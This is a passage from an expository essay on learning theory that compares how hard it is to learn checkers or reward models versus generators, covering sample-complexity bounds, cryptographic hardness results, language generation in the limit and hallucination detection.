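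Much depends on how training measures simplicity. If it measures program length, the checker has almost no advantage. Anyone with a program for checking tours can turn it into a generator with a few extra lines, by adding a loop that tries every list of cities until one passes, although the generator may take years to run. A checker is much simpler than a generator only under a measure that also counts computation, such as circuit size.

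Swamy and colleagues describe the bias as favouring circuits of lower depth, which takes the amount of computation into account. But they also list as a possible explanation the view that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs regardless of how long they run. If that were the whole explanation, the gap between checkers and generators would nearly disappear.

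They use their own maze to illustrate how the data requirements could differ. They write that learning an accurate reward model only requires seeing that some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are preferred to anything else, while learning the policy requires data that rank the directions at every cell. This is convincing when the checker applies one rule throughout the maze and the policy treats each cell as a separate fact. But a policy learner that knew the walls and the goal could calculate every direction without further data. If neither learner knew the walls, the reward model would also need examples from all over the maze, because a valid route shows only that the passages along it are open.

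### Learning to answer from correct answers

The bound for generators above requires every problem to have exactly one right answer, which is why the maze needed a fixed rule for ties. Most tasks that people give language models have many right answers, and the training data usually show only one.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation. The learner sees questions, each with an answer from a demonstrator, but never sees a label or an answer marked as wrong. It then has to answer new questions nearly as well as the demonstrator. The paper compares two assumptions that could make this possible. Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the way the demonstrator picks answers belongs to a known class Π. Under the reward-class assumption, the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a known class R, and the demonstrator may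 pick among the correct answers in any way.

When the demonstrator always answers correctly, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators. Any class of N demonstrators gives a class of at most N rules, since each demonstrator corresponds to a rule that accepts every answer that demonstrator might give. But even one rule can allow a very large number of demonstrators. Suppose a rule allows three correct answers to each of ten questions. A demonstrator might use any non-empty selection of the three, which makes seven possibilities per question and over 280 million in all, without counting differences in how often the demonstrator gives each answer.

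Developers usually train on demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. This works well if Π is small and contains the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is always correct, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to log |Π| / ε. But maximum likelihood can fail completely if only the reward class is small. Joshi and colleagues show this with just two rules for questions answered with 0 or 1. One rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both rules. A policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others therefore still maximizes likelihood. If most questions are new, this policy can be wrong almost every time, however many examples it has seen.

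Shrinking the policy class to match the reward class does not fix this. Suppose each rule has one policy, which picks uniformly at random from the answers the rule accepts. For some question, the true rule accepts 101 answers and a rival rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. The true rule's policy gives it with probability 1/101, and the rival's policy with probability 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival's policy, whose answers are right 1% of the time.

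Joshi and colleagues found a method that does work. It starts by giving every rule in R a weight of 1, and always gives the answer accepted by the rules with the most total weight. After receiving the demonstrator's answer, it removes every rule that rejects that answer and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the method's own answer. It gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right.

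The total weight cannot rise. The rules supporting the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those supporting the demonstrator's, so the update removes at least as much weight as the doubling adds. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the weight of the true rule doubles. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, or 20 for a class of 2^20 rules. A plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data can make more than half a million mistakes on a class of the same size.

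The same method can learn from a fixed set of examples, and the number it needs grows as (log |R| + log(1/δ)) / ε, the same form as the bound for learning the checker from labelled answers. A small class of checkers thus also makes it possible to learn a generator from few examples, at least when the demonstrations are correct. In the example with answers 0 and 1, the generator is easier to learn from these data than the checker, because the learner can safely answer 0 on every question but cannot determine from any number of correct demonstrations whether 1 would also be acceptable.

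The theorem is about how much data is needed, and it doesn't reduce the computation. The method is impractical for training a large network because it keeps a separate weight for every rule in the class. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of log |R| as the number of bits in the network's weights. For a network with a billion 32-bit weights, the method would have to keep track of up to 2^(32 billion) rules and, for every question, search all possible answers for the one with the most weight.

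If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that this slower rate is unavoidable in general for a learner that gives one answer. They also showed that if the learner gives two or more answers and is scored on the best of them, the rate returns to 1/ε, however bad the demonstrator is.

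They explain the difference with a question that has two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, a learner that must choose one answer needs about 3,400 demonstrations to be 99% sure which answer is more common. A learner that may give two answers can give both and needs no demonstrations.

Additional answers also reduce the effect of the size of the reward class, from log |R| to log |R| / log k. For 2^20 rules, with ε and δ as in the maze, Chakraborty and Ma prove an upper bound of about 1,500 demonstrations for two answers and about 600 for 16. This second reduction can disappear if the learner must do well under every rule in the class at once, though the faster rate in ε remains. Scoring the best of k answers also assumes that someone can tell which one is best. To use these results, a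 developer needs a reliable checker when the system is in use, and only the generator needs less training data.

### Demonstrations compared with reward labels

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proved a result that does favour training with a checker. It compared two ways of improving a language model's written reasoning. Methods without verification train the model to copy n examples of an expert's reasoning. Methods with verification collect n reward labels for the model's own attempts and use these to improve it. An attempt can be up to H tokens (words or parts of words) long. It earns one point for each of the H tokens left after it reaches the right answer, so quicker solutions earn more.

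Under their conditions, any method that only copies the expert can fall short by on the order of H/√n. A simple method with verification falls short by at most about H · ln(|R|/δ) / n, where R is the class of reward functions it picks from. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many demonstrations but only twice as many labels. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall without verification grows as √H, while the bound with verification does not grow with H.

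The result depends largely on two conditions. The model's correct solutions must vary, for example in length or style, so that they earn different rewards. The model must also have a reasonable chance of doing noticeably better than its own average, or there would be no good attempts for the labels to identify. The two methods also learn from different data. Labels on the model's own attempts give direct information about the reward, unlike an expert's solutions. Setlur and colleagues write that they do not assume learning to verify is easier than learning to generate. Swamy and colleagues cite the result in support of their own hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about a reward model and a policy that learn from the same comparisons.

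The slow rate for copying is consistent with the fast rate that Joshi and colleagues proved, because the fast rate requires a demonstrator who always earns the highest possible reward. A demonstrator whose solutions to the same problem earn different rewards must sometimes earn less. For such demonstrators, Chakraborty and Ma also found a slow rate when the learner gives only one answer.

The advantage of verification also depends on the size of the reward class, which appears in the bound for learning with labels but not in the one for copying. Ignoring constants, the bound for learning with labels is smaller once the number of examples, n, exceeds the square of ln(|R|/δ). For a class of 2^20 reward functions and δ = 0.01, that takes about 340 examples. For a class containing every setting of a network with 1.4 billion weights, it takes about 10^21. Real reward models need far less data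 than such counts would imply, but explaining why again requires assuming something like a bias towards simple functions.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) cites these rates to justify a learned checker for robots that open doors and lift objects, and concludes that using a verifier is "asymptotically more data-efficient". This is correct for a fixed class of reward functions as the number of examples grows without limit, if the conditions hold. It does not show whether a thousand labels would help a particular robot more than a thousand demonstrations.

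## If few examples are enough, can training find the checker?

Sample complexity bounds assume that the learner always finds a hypothesis that fits the data, however long the search takes. But even when the data contain enough information to identify the right checker, there may be no practical way to find it. Cryptography relies on this and provides examples of fast checkers that no efficient learner can find.

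### A checker with a hidden key

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell F_k from a function whose outputs come from coin tosses, even if the algorithm can request outputs for inputs it chooses. Cryptographers commonly treat AES, a standard cipher for internet traffic and stored files, as such a function. With a 128-bit key, AES maps each 128-bit input to a 128-bit output.

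A checker that accepts a pair (x, y) when y = F_k(x) runs fast, since it only has to encrypt x with k and compare the result with y. A learner that knows everything about this checker except the key has 2^128 possible keys to choose from. By the finite-class bound, about 9,300 labelled examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% probability. Two accepted pairs are almost always enough to identify the key. A wrong key produces the right output for a given input with probability about 2^−128, so on average about one wrong key will fit a single pair, and almost certainly none will fit two.

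Finding the key by trying every possibility would take about ten trillion years on a computer that tested 10^18 keys per second, and nobody has published a much faster method.

Pseudorandomness also prevents an efficient learner from finding any other hypothesis that predicts the labels, which would work as well as the key. If half the examples are accepted pairs (x, F_k(x)) and the other half combine x with a random string, a learner cannot score well by rejecting everything. For a new x, an efficient learner cannot tell F_k(x) from a random string, so it cannot label pairs noticeably better than by guessing. This limit applies to gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, as long as the network size and the number of training steps are polynomial.

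*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) also uses AES to show that a function can be easy to compute but hard to learn, and notes that the difficulty disappears for a learner with unlimited computing power. The paper cites related work by Jiang and colleagues, who measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Such a learner can extract almost no structure from the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

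Anyone who has the key can produce an accepted answer by encrypting x, which is as easy as checking one. The hidden-key checker therefore lacks the gap that P ≠ NP is about, where answers are easy to check but hard to produce.

### Masking the certificates

A small change adds that gap. Let x be a problem whose certificates are hard to find, and let the checker accept y when y XOR F_k(x) is a certificate for x. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying it twice with the same string restores the original, so F_k(x) acts as a removable mask on the certificate. No real task looks like this. The construction only tests whether a fast checker for a hard-to-solve problem must also be learnable.

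In factoring, for example, the problem x is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, either prime is a certificate, and F_k outputs a 1,024-bit mask. Whoever prepares the training data picks the primes first, multiplies them, and masks one of them to get an accepted answer. A certificate chosen before the problem is called planted. No publicly known method can factor products of this size on ordinary computers. One could also plant a tour in a random map, but simple methods often find tours on random maps.

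Anyone who holds the key can check an answer by unmasking it and doing one division. Even with the key, producing an accepted answer is as hard as factoring, because unmasking the answer reveals a factor of x. So if factoring is hard, checking an answer is easier than producing one for anyone who holds the key, which is the gap Leike appeals to.

For a learner without the key, the class still contains 2^128 checkers, so the bound is about 9,300 examples. A single accepted answer almost certainly identifies the key, because a wrong key would turn it into a random-looking 1,024-bit string, which is practically never a factor of x. Yet on balanced data no efficient learner does noticeably better than chance.

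The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some efficient learner, after training, labels new examples correctly 60% of the time. One could then use it to build a tester that breaks the pseudorandom function. The tester can query an unknown function and must decide whether it is F_k for a random key or a truly random function. It picks primes, multiplies them, and queries the unknown function for the masks needed to create accepted answers. It uses random strings for rejected answers. Then it trains the learner on these examples and tests it on new ones.

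If the unknown function is F_k, the learner is right 60% of the time. If it is truly random, the mask for a new problem is a fresh, uniformly random string, so the accepted answer is also uniformly random, just like a rejected one, and the learner is right only 50% of the time. The tester could then tell the two cases apart by counting correct labels over many runs, and this contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. The argument needs planted certificates because the tester has to create accepted answers without solving any hard problem.

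In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for pseudorandom functions with one-bit outputs. A learner with error ε can be turned into a tester that is more likely to answer "pseudorandom" for a pseudorandom function than for a truly random one. The difference in probability is at least 1/2 − ε − α/2, where α is the probability that a test input already appeared in training. With an error of 1% and almost no repeats, the difference is at least about 49 percentage points.

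A similar argument shows that no efficient learner can produce accepted answers to new problems without the key. Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved more generally that if some class of functions is hard to learn from labelled data that an efficient process can generate, then learning to generate is also hard for some class. The second class may be richer than the first, so the theorem does not compare checking with producing on a single task.

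### Simple functions that are hard to learn

Functions much simpler than AES, which was designed to resist analysis, are also hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant proved this in 1994, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, for Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of constant depth, and finite automata, which read their input one symbol at a time and keep track only of which of a limited number of states they are in. An efficient algorithm that could learn any one of these classes, even with accuracy slightly above 50%, could break the RSA cryptosystem and factor a large family of integers. The result holds for any form of hypothesis that the learner can evaluate in polynomial time, so changing the network's architecture does not help.

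TC⁰ is the class of functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. It contains everything a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass. If RSA is secure, a checker in this class can be impossible to learn efficiently, even though it is shallow and fast.

Kearns and Valiant arrived at these results by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes an encryption function f and keeps secret the information needed to invert it. Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt any message x herself, so she can make as many examples of correct decryption, (f(x), x), as she likes. Alice decrypts with a small circuit. If Eve could learn that circuit from her examples, she could read everything sent to Alice.

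Kearns and Valiant compare public-key encryption with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob share a long list of random bits and use each bit once. Eve cannot learn to decrypt these messages either, however much computing power she has, because old messages contain no information about the bits still to come. In the public-key case, her examples do contain the information she needs, and the only obstacle is the computation required to extract it.

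Their RSA example shows how simple the function can be. The input is an encrypted message together with its successive squares, and the label is the last bit of the original message. Decryption raises the encrypted message to a secret power. Since the input includes the squares, a shallow circuit can do this by multiplying the right ones. Anyone who can guess the last bit slightly better than chance can recover the whole message, by an earlier theorem.

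Developers often collect labels on answers they have chosen, such as their own generator's, instead of on a fixed sample. Kearns and Valiant note that choosing what to label helps with finite automata, which an efficient algorithm can learn if it can request labels for particular inputs. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that it does not help with Boolean formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits, under the same cryptographic assumptions.

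### What P = NP would mean for learning

All of these hardness results would fail if P = NP, because finding a small circuit that fits the data is an NP search problem. The circuit is the certificate, and we can check it by running it on every example. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a small circuit that fits whenever one exists. By the finite-class bound, a small circuit that fits enough examples will probably be accurate on new ones too. Blanc and colleagues note that Valiant pointed this out in 1984.

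For example, the circuit that checks tours of 20 cities has a description of about 770,000 bits. A learner could find such a description one bit at a time by asking whether any description that begins with the bits chosen so far fits all the examples. Each question is in NP, so if P = NP, the learner could answer all 770,000 in polynomial time. The same method would recover the hidden 128-bit key in 128 questions.

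Leike took P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some solutions are harder to produce than to check, as a reason for optimism about oversight. The conjecture is less welcome for learned checkers. If P = NP, every checker with a small circuit would be efficiently learnable, so fast checkers that no efficient learner can find are possible only if P ≠ NP.

No one knows whether P ≠ NP implies that some fast checkers are unlearnable. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao proved that a large class of standard proof techniques cannot establish this implication unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hidden-key and masked-certificate examples rest on a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, whereas P ≠ NP guarantees hardness only on the worst inputs.

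Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function f. They can also use f to generate hard problems with planted certificates, by picking a random w and giving f(w) as the problem, with w as its certificate. So if one-way functions exist, there are problems whose solutions are easier to check than to produce, and there are fast checkers that no efficient learner can find. Conversely, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved in 1993 that without one-way functions, efficient learning would be possible on average, for typical target functions and for data that an efficient process can generate.

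### Natural tasks and pretrained models

These theorems rule out an algorithm that learns every function in some class, but developers don't need one. An algorithm can trivially "learn" any single checker that is built into it. The hidden-key checker is hard to learn because its key is drawn at random and the learner has only labelled examples to infer it from. People's standards for a good summary don't come from a random key, and training has produced useful reward models and checkers for school arithmetic from modest amounts of data. The hardness results show that fast checking does not guarantee learnability, but they don't show that learning will fail on any particular natural task.

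Reward models also usually start from a pretrained language model. Zhao similarly observes that recent successes in training models to reason by reinforcement learning build on pretrained models and use structured checks of the answers. Pretraining would not help with the hidden-key checker, though. Blanc and colleagues use a definition of pseudorandomness that covers attackers who receive advice of polynomial length before anyone draws the key, and pretrained weights are advice of this kind. Pretraining can help when the standard for a good answer is related to text the model has seen. For example, millions of documents contain proofs and corrections of proofs, so a few labels may be enough to draw out a rule that the model has mostly learned. How far this holds for judging a new research plan is an empirical question.

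Large networks may also make the search easier. Kearns and Valiant describe a result by Pitt and Valiant on formulas that join two lists of conditions by OR, such as "(a and not b) or (c and d)". Finding an accurate formula of this form is NP-hard. But every such formula can be rewritten as a list of two-part conditions that must all hold, here "a or c", "a or d", "not b or c" and "not b or d". A learner can find such a list quickly by starting with every possible two-part condition and deleting any that a positive example violates.

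The faster learner uses a larger class. With 100 variables, there are at most 3^200 formulas of the original form, and the finite-class bound for 1% error and 99% confidence is about 22,000 examples. There are 19,900 two-part conditions and up to 2^19,900 lists of them, which raises the bound to about 1.4 million examples. Restricting a learner to a small class of simple checkers can therefore reduce the data it needs but make the computation intractable.

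### How much depends on the data

PAC learning requires success on every distribution of inputs, including those that no efficient process could generate. Blanc and colleagues studied what changes if the learner only has to succeed on samplable distributions, which a polynomial-size circuit can produce from random bits. They constructed a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn under the usual definition, but that a simple algorithm can learn in polynomial time from samplable data.

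Their construction uses an "evasive set", a very large set of inputs of which any small circuit can produce only a limited number with much probability. For instance, the 2^100 strings of 100 bits include such a set with at least 2^50 members, or about 10^15. For any circuit of 10,000 gates that generates inputs, one can set aside about 1.3 million members of the set, ignoring constants, so that the circuit has less than a 10% chance of producing any of the others.

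The functions in the class output 0 everywhere outside the evasive set and can take any values inside it. If the data were spread evenly over the set, a learner would have to see a large share of its 10^15 members. But a learner given samplable data can memorise the labels it has seen and answer 0 for everything else. VC dimension does not depend on where the inputs come from, so it greatly overstates the difficulty of learning from samplable data.

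A second construction applies to functions with small circuits, where only computation can make learning hard. Blanc and colleagues restrict a pseudorandom function to a set that is hard to sample from (an evasive set) but whose members are easy to recognise. The resulting class is hard to learn under the usual definition but easy to learn on samplable data. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, and also relies on a new conjecture that there are large evasive sets with a fast membership test. The existence of such sets would imply P ≠ NP.

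Samplability does not make the hidden-key or masked-certificate checkers learnable. Random strings and products of random primes are easy to generate, and a pseudorandom function is hard to learn on uniformly random inputs. Blanc and colleagues regard samplability as a minimum requirement for realistic data, which surely have much more structure. Even simple repetition would help, because a learner that had seen half of the test problems in training could remember those answers and guess the rest, for an accuracy of up to 75%.

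Even among samplable distributions, the difficulty of learning can change abruptly. For any circuit size s, Blanc and colleagues constructed a class that takes polynomially many examples to learn when a circuit of size s generates the inputs, and exponentially many when the generating circuit can be larger by a factor of about n log s, where n is the input length. For inputs of 100 bits and a circuit of 10,000 gates, that factor is about 1,300, ignoring constants. They also proved a version for functions with small circuits, where the larger generator makes learning computationally intractable if one-way functions exist. A language model also generates answers from random bits, so a developer could learn a checker of this kind from a small model's outputs but fail to learn the same checker from a much larger model's outputs.

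## When is it easier to learn to produce than to learn to check?

An efficient learner can neither check nor produce answers when the key is hidden, as in the previous section. On other tasks, it can learn to produce valid answers but not to check them. This is possible because a generator chooses its own answers and can stay within a small part of the task where it is always right, while a checker has to judge whatever anyone submits.

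### The largest number plus one

Suppose that either all integers are valid, or only those from −i upward are, for some unknown non-negative integer i. A learner sees only valid integers, one after another, and every valid integer eventually appears.

After seeing just one example, a generator can always produce a valid new number by adding one to the largest number seen so far. This works because if a possible set contains a number, it also contains every larger number.

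The checker must work out which negative numbers are valid. Suppose some learner could always settle on the right set after finitely many examples. An adversary can defeat it by showing 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The learner must make this guess at some point, or it would fail when that set is the right one. The adversary then shows −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. The full stream contains every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner never stops returning to wrong guesses. If the smallest number so far is −7, no number of valid examples can show that −8 is invalid.

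This argument requires that, from some moment on, the checker is right about every integer. A weaker standard requires only that the checker's verdict on each particular number eventually becomes right and stays right. A simple rule meets this standard by accepting every number at least as large as the smallest one seen. The rule is sound, but it is not complete, because if all integers are valid, it wrongly rejects infinitely many of them at every moment.

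The impossibility comes from requiring an exact checker, and the rule also does well under the PAC standard, which allows a small average error. If the valid examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the next one is smaller than all m previous ones with probability at most 1/(m + 1). After 99 examples, the rule therefore rejects a new valid number at most 1% of the time on average.

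### Identification and generation in the limit

Theorists call the set of valid strings a language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied identification in the limit, in which a learner sees only valid strings and must eventually settle on the right language. He showed that no learner can always do this, even when the language is known to be one that a finite automaton can recognise.

Dana Angluin later found the exact condition under which identification is possible, which *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) restates in modern terms. Each language in the family must have a "tell-tale", a finite subset that no strictly smaller language in the family also contains. For "from −7 upward", the number −7 is a tell-tale. "All integers" has none, because any finite set of integers also fits inside "from −k upward" for some k. If we removed "all integers" from the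 family, the learner could identify the set from the smallest number seen.

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a weaker goal, generation in the limit, in which the learner only has to reach a point after which every string it outputs is new and valid. They proved that this is possible for every countable family of infinite languages, meaning every family whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are only countably many computer programs, so the result covers any family of infinite languages that programs can recognise.

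For a finite family, the generator keeps track of the languages that contain all the examples so far and outputs a new string that they all share. It fails only if these languages share finitely many strings and the examples have used them all. A finite family has a largest finite overlap, so once there are more distinct examples than strings in that overlap, the generator always has a valid string to output. Li and colleagues extend this to an infinite list by treating its first n languages as a finite family. They increase n as examples arrive, but slowly enough that the distinct examples always outnumber the strings in the largest finite overlap among the first n languages. Once those n languages include the right one, every output is valid, although the generator gets no feedback to indicate that this has happened.

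The guarantee covers only the validity of the outputs, so they may lack variety. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* that the 2024 method may draw its outputs from an ever smaller part of the language, which they call mode collapse. The integer generator has the same defect, since it soon stops producing negative numbers even if all of them are valid. Researchers have proposed several requirements for broader coverage, many of which are as hard, or nearly as hard, as identification.

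Limiting memory also affects generation and identification differently. Kleinberg and colleagues show that generation remains possible for every countable family of languages even if the generator remembers only the current example. Their generator outputs an infinite set of strings each time, and no example may repeat forever. With five possible languages, such a generator can guarantee that its sets cover a sixth of the right language infinitely often, but in the worst case it can guarantee no more than that. If it can store three examples of its choice, it can cover nearly all of the language. In identification, a learner that remembers only its last guess can fail with just three possible languages.

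### When the checker also sees wrong answers

Developers usually train reward models on bad answers as well as good ones, so a fairer comparison gives the checker labelled examples. Li and colleagues compare generation with PAC learning and with online learning, in which the learner predicts each label before seeing it and must make few mistakes. They require the generator to make no mistakes once it has seen a fixed number of distinct valid examples, whichever set in the family is the right one. They prove that neither kind of learnability implies this requirement or follows from it.

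In one of their families, zero and all the negative integers are always valid, and so is some unknown selection of positive integers. A generator can output negative numbers without seeing any examples, but a checker has to learn separately whether each positive integer is valid. Any d positive integers can have any of the 2^d possible combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is infinite and no number of labelled examples, even with wrong answers included, guarantees a low error on every distribution.

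The generator can lose this advantage if we add a single possibility, though. Suppose the valid set might also be exactly the positive integers. A generator that has seen only positive numbers can no longer safely output a negative one, and Li and colleagues prove that no fixed number of examples is enough any more. By contrast, a PAC-learnable family always remains PAC learnable when one set is added.

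In another of their families, checking is easier to learn than producing. Divide the positive integers into the blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. The valid set consists of one block plus either all the even negative integers or all the odd ones. After seeing 4, 5 and 6, a generator cannot tell whether to output an even or an odd negative number, and the two possible sets have no other members in common. Since the blocks grow without limit, the generator can face this problem after any number of examples.

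An online learner of the checker that starts by rejecting everything makes at most two mistakes. It learns the block from the first valid positive number, and whether even or odd negative numbers are valid from the first valid negative one. But this learner sees labels, while the generator sees only valid numbers. A single labelled negative number would solve the generator's problem too, so the difference in difficulty comes from the data rather than the tasks.

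### Detecting hallucinations

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this framework to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Their detector receives a stream of true statements from an unknown language K and can check whether any given statement is in G, the model's set of outputs. It must eventually decide correctly whether G contains anything outside K. They prove that such detection is possible for a countable family of languages exactly when identification is possible.

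To see why, suppose the model can output any integer. The detector should then report no hallucinations if all integers are valid, and hallucinations otherwise. The adversary that defeated the checker defeats this detector in the same way.

Karbasi and colleagues present a second family as impossible, one where the valid numbers are the multiples of an unknown positive integer. This seems to be a mistake, because the smallest number seen so far eventually equals that integer. Identification is therefore possible, and by their own theorem detection is too.

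Detection becomes possible for every countable family if the stream contains all statements, true and false, with correct labels. The detector can answer "no hallucinations" until it meets a false statement in G, and "hallucinations" from then on. This works because any false statement in G will eventually appear in the stream. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, which supplies negative examples.

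The support is limited. The stream eventually labels every possible statement, which no group of experts could do, and a report of no hallucinations is always provisional. The verdict also covers everything the model might output, whereas a reward model scores one answer at a time. The integer rule, with its 1% error, shows that some checkers can be learned without negative examples if a few mistakes are acceptable. Other families need negative examples even then. In Joshi and colleagues' two-rule example, a learner that sees only the correct answer 0 can never tell whether 1 is also correct.

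### How many examples generation takes

Generation can be possible in the limit but still impractical. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) studies how many distinct examples a generator needs before it is always right, for finite families of languages. The number depends on the largest finite overlap among the languages. If two infinite languages share exactly a million strings, an adversary can show all of them first, leaving no new string that is certain to be in the correct language, so the generator needs 1,000,001 examples.

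For context-free languages, which include the syntax of many programming languages, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even for a family of only two languages. Given any program, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars whose languages share exactly 2^t strings if the program halts after t steps. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient number of examples would therefore give an upper bound on how many steps the program could take before halting. This bound would make it possible to decide, for every program, whether it ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

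For languages that finite automata recognise, a sufficient number of examples is computable, but it grows as a double exponential in the number of languages. For some families of four languages, 2^81 examples (about 2 × 10^24) are not enough, although each language has an automaton with at most 6k states, where k is a fixed constant. Some simpler classes still need exponentially many examples, including the pattern languages, which meet Angluin's condition and so can be identified in the limit.

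With labelled random examples, by contrast, the finite-class bound for choosing among four checkers is only about 120 examples, for an error of at most 5% with 99% probability. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the generator must never be wrong and an adversary selects its examples, while the checker may err on 5% of examples that arrive at random. If the generator's examples were also random, a string from outside the overlap would often appear early and resolve the ambiguity. The lower bounds show that generation can require many examples in the worst case, but not that it is harder than checking under equal conditions.

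### Sampling and calculating probabilities

The results so far mostly ignore computation. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, study learners that must run in polynomial time. The learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution over bit strings and must return either a generator, which turns random bits into new samples, or an evaluator, which takes a string and returns its probability. An evaluator gives a number instead of a verdict on whether the string is correct, so it is not a checker in the usual sense.

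In one class of distributions, each output bit is the OR of at most three hidden random bits, so it is 0 only if all of those bits are 0. An output with three inputs is 0 one time in eight. Two such outputs are both 0 one time in 64 if they share no inputs, one time in 32 if they share one, and one time in 16 if they share two. By measuring these frequencies for small groups of outputs, a learner can reconstruct the circuit and reproduce the distribution exactly.

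Calculating the probability of a given string is much harder. If an OR of hidden bits a and b outputs 1, then a or b must be 1. A string of outputs gives a list of such conditions, and its probability is the share of hidden inputs that satisfy them all. Counting these inputs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the certificates of any problem in NP. Kearns and colleagues conclude that small evaluators for this class probably do not exist, so no learner could return one.

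However, it is easy to check whether the same circuit can produce a given string. The checker sets every hidden bit that feeds a 0 output to 0 and all the others to 1. If the circuit then outputs the string, the answer is yes. Otherwise, no setting of the hidden bits produces it. So this example shows that generating can be easier than calculating probabilities, but not that it can be easier than checking.

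Another class in the same paper, Hidden Coin, has small evaluators that are hard to find. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when a perfect square is divided by N. For N = 21, the squares that have no factor in common with 21 are 1, 4 and 16, while 5, 17 and 20 are among the non-squares. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise squares quickly, but when N is large, nobody knows an efficient way to tell squares from certain non-squares without the primes.

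Each Hidden Coin distribution outputs N and a second number, which is a random square modulo N with some fixed probability r and a random non-square otherwise. An evaluator would have to tell squares from non-squares. A generator can pick a number from the sample at random and multiply it by a random square, modulo N, which doesn't change whether it is a square. With N = 21, for example, multiplying the non-square 17 by the square 4 gives 68, which leaves the remainder 5, another non-square. The output has nearly the right proportion of squares, although neither the learner nor the generator can recognise one. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that any efficient learner here must produce a large generator, such as one that stores the whole sample.

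Xiao proves a similar result for a checker that gives a verdict. If both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, as 3 and 7 do, anyone who knows N can produce correctly labelled examples by choosing a random x and outputting either x² with the label "square" or −x² with the label "non-square". Learning to produce labelled examples is therefore easy once the learner can get N from the data. Learning to label a given number is infeasible if recognising squares is hard, because the checker has to start from the number and cannot choose x first. Extra negative examples would not help, since the learner can already generate as many labelled non-squares as it likes.

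Learning to check can also be easier than learning to produce. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but not a generator. For example, suppose each sample contains the same public key, a random n-bit message and the only valid signature for that message. One sample reveals the public key, which is enough to verify any signature, so the evaluator can return a probability of 2^−n for a correctly signed message and 0 for anything else. A generator would have to sign new messages without the private key, which a secure signature scheme prevents.

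Neither producing nor checking is easier to learn for every class of distributions. Kearns and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can find either an evaluator or a generator for all the distributions that polynomial-size circuits can produce.

### A lower bound on errors in generation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them, which seems to contradict many of these examples. They divide the plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In their classification problem, half the examples are valid strings from the training distribution p, and half are errors picked uniformly from E. They turn a language model into a classifier by accepting a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the probability that the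 model generates an error, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set of accepted strings.

The proof splits twice err_iiv into the share of errors that the classifier accepts and the share of valid examples that it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid examples rejected is at most δ more than the probability that the model generates a rejected string, which is either an error or valid. The valid rejected strings have a total model probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. Adding these parts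 gives the bound.

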